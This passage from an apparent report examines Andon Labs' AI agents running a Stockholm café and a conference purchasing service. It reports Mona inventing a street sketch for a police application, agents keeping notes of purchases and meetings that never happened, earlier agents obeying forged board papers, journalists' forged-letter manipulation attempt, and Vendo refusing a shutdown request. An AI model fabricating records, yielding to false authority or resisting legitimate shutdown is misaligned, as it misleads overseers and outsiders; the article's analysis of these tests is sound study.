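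A loss in the first few months doesn't show that a person would have done better. New shops often lose money at first, and this one had to pay two full-time staff. Andon Labs would need a similar shop with a human manager for a fair comparison.

### The café in Stockholm

The café's agent, Mona, made stranger purchases than Luna. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its worst purchases, including 3,000 nitrile gloves and 6,000 napkins, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

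Neither Willison nor the passages he quotes name the model behind Mona, so these mistakes may have nothing to do with Claude. They differ from most of Claudius's bad purchases because no customer had asked for these things. Mona apparently bought them without taking into account what the kitchen could do or how much the café would use.

Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. At 10 purchases a day and one napkin per purchase, 6,000 napkins would last 600 days. On many days, the model cost at least as much to run as the café earned in revenue. If 10 customers spend $8 each and the model costs $80 that day, the café has nothing left for coffee, wages or rent. A human manager might well cost more than $80 a day, so the small number of customers is probably a bigger problem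 than the price of the model.

Mona also made up a sketch of a street it had never seen and included it in an application to the police for outdoor seating. The police sent the application back for revision. Mona eventually got the permit, and Petersson said the café had also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

When Mona ordered the wrong thing, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Willison objected that the suppliers and the police had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thought a person should check any action that affects outsiders. Human review had stopped the email to MIT in 2025, but many of Mona's emails evidently went out unchecked.

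### Vendo and the forged letter

Before the June conference, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, whose job was to buy essential items for attendees. Lichtenberg's article doesn't name the model. The journalists immediately tried to break it, much as The Wall Street Journal's staff had done with Claudius.

Vendo refused to buy edible insects, firearms or marijuana, although marijuana is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place. One editor then used Claude to write a letter on the hotel's letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff and instructing Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected the letter too. In the earlier newsroom trial, Claudius and Seymour Cash had recognised forged board papers as a probable fraud but eventually obeyed them.

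The refusal is encouraging, but it may not show that Vendo can resist false authority. Petersson said he was relieved that it wasn't so easy to get illegal goods from an AI, which suggests that the letter was meant to support a request for something forbidden. A model may refuse to buy a gun no matter who approves it. In phase one, Claudius refused requests for methamphetamine even though it could be talked into giving away tungsten cubes. The journalists could have tested Vendo better with a forged letter asking for something harmless and expensive, such as 25 free hoodies. They could also have kept arguing, since the newsroom agents gave in only after further discussion.

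A Fortune employee also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, but it refused. Refusing was right if the employee had no authority over Vendo, because an agent that any customer can switch off is easy to sabotage, but refusing the same request from Andon Labs would be a serious fault. Lichtenberg doesn't report whether Vendo asked who had authorised the shutdown, so the refusal could reflect good judgement or a tendency to refuse any shutdown request.

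Vendo did worse at its actual job. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders, and its notes listed purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said it was very good at a single task but got "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once.

Claudius also had to handle many conversations at once in phase one, before Andon Labs split it into parallel branches. Lichtenberg writes that the company's larger businesses use a lead agent with others under it for tasks such as purchasing, but doesn't say whether Vendo had such help.

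The false notes were probably more harmful than the forgetting. An agent that doesn't remember whether it ordered an item might still check, but it has no reason to if its notes say "bought". Claudius had also recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. Andon Labs could prevent false purchase notes by having the software mark an item as bought only when a supplier confirms the order or a charge appears on the card.
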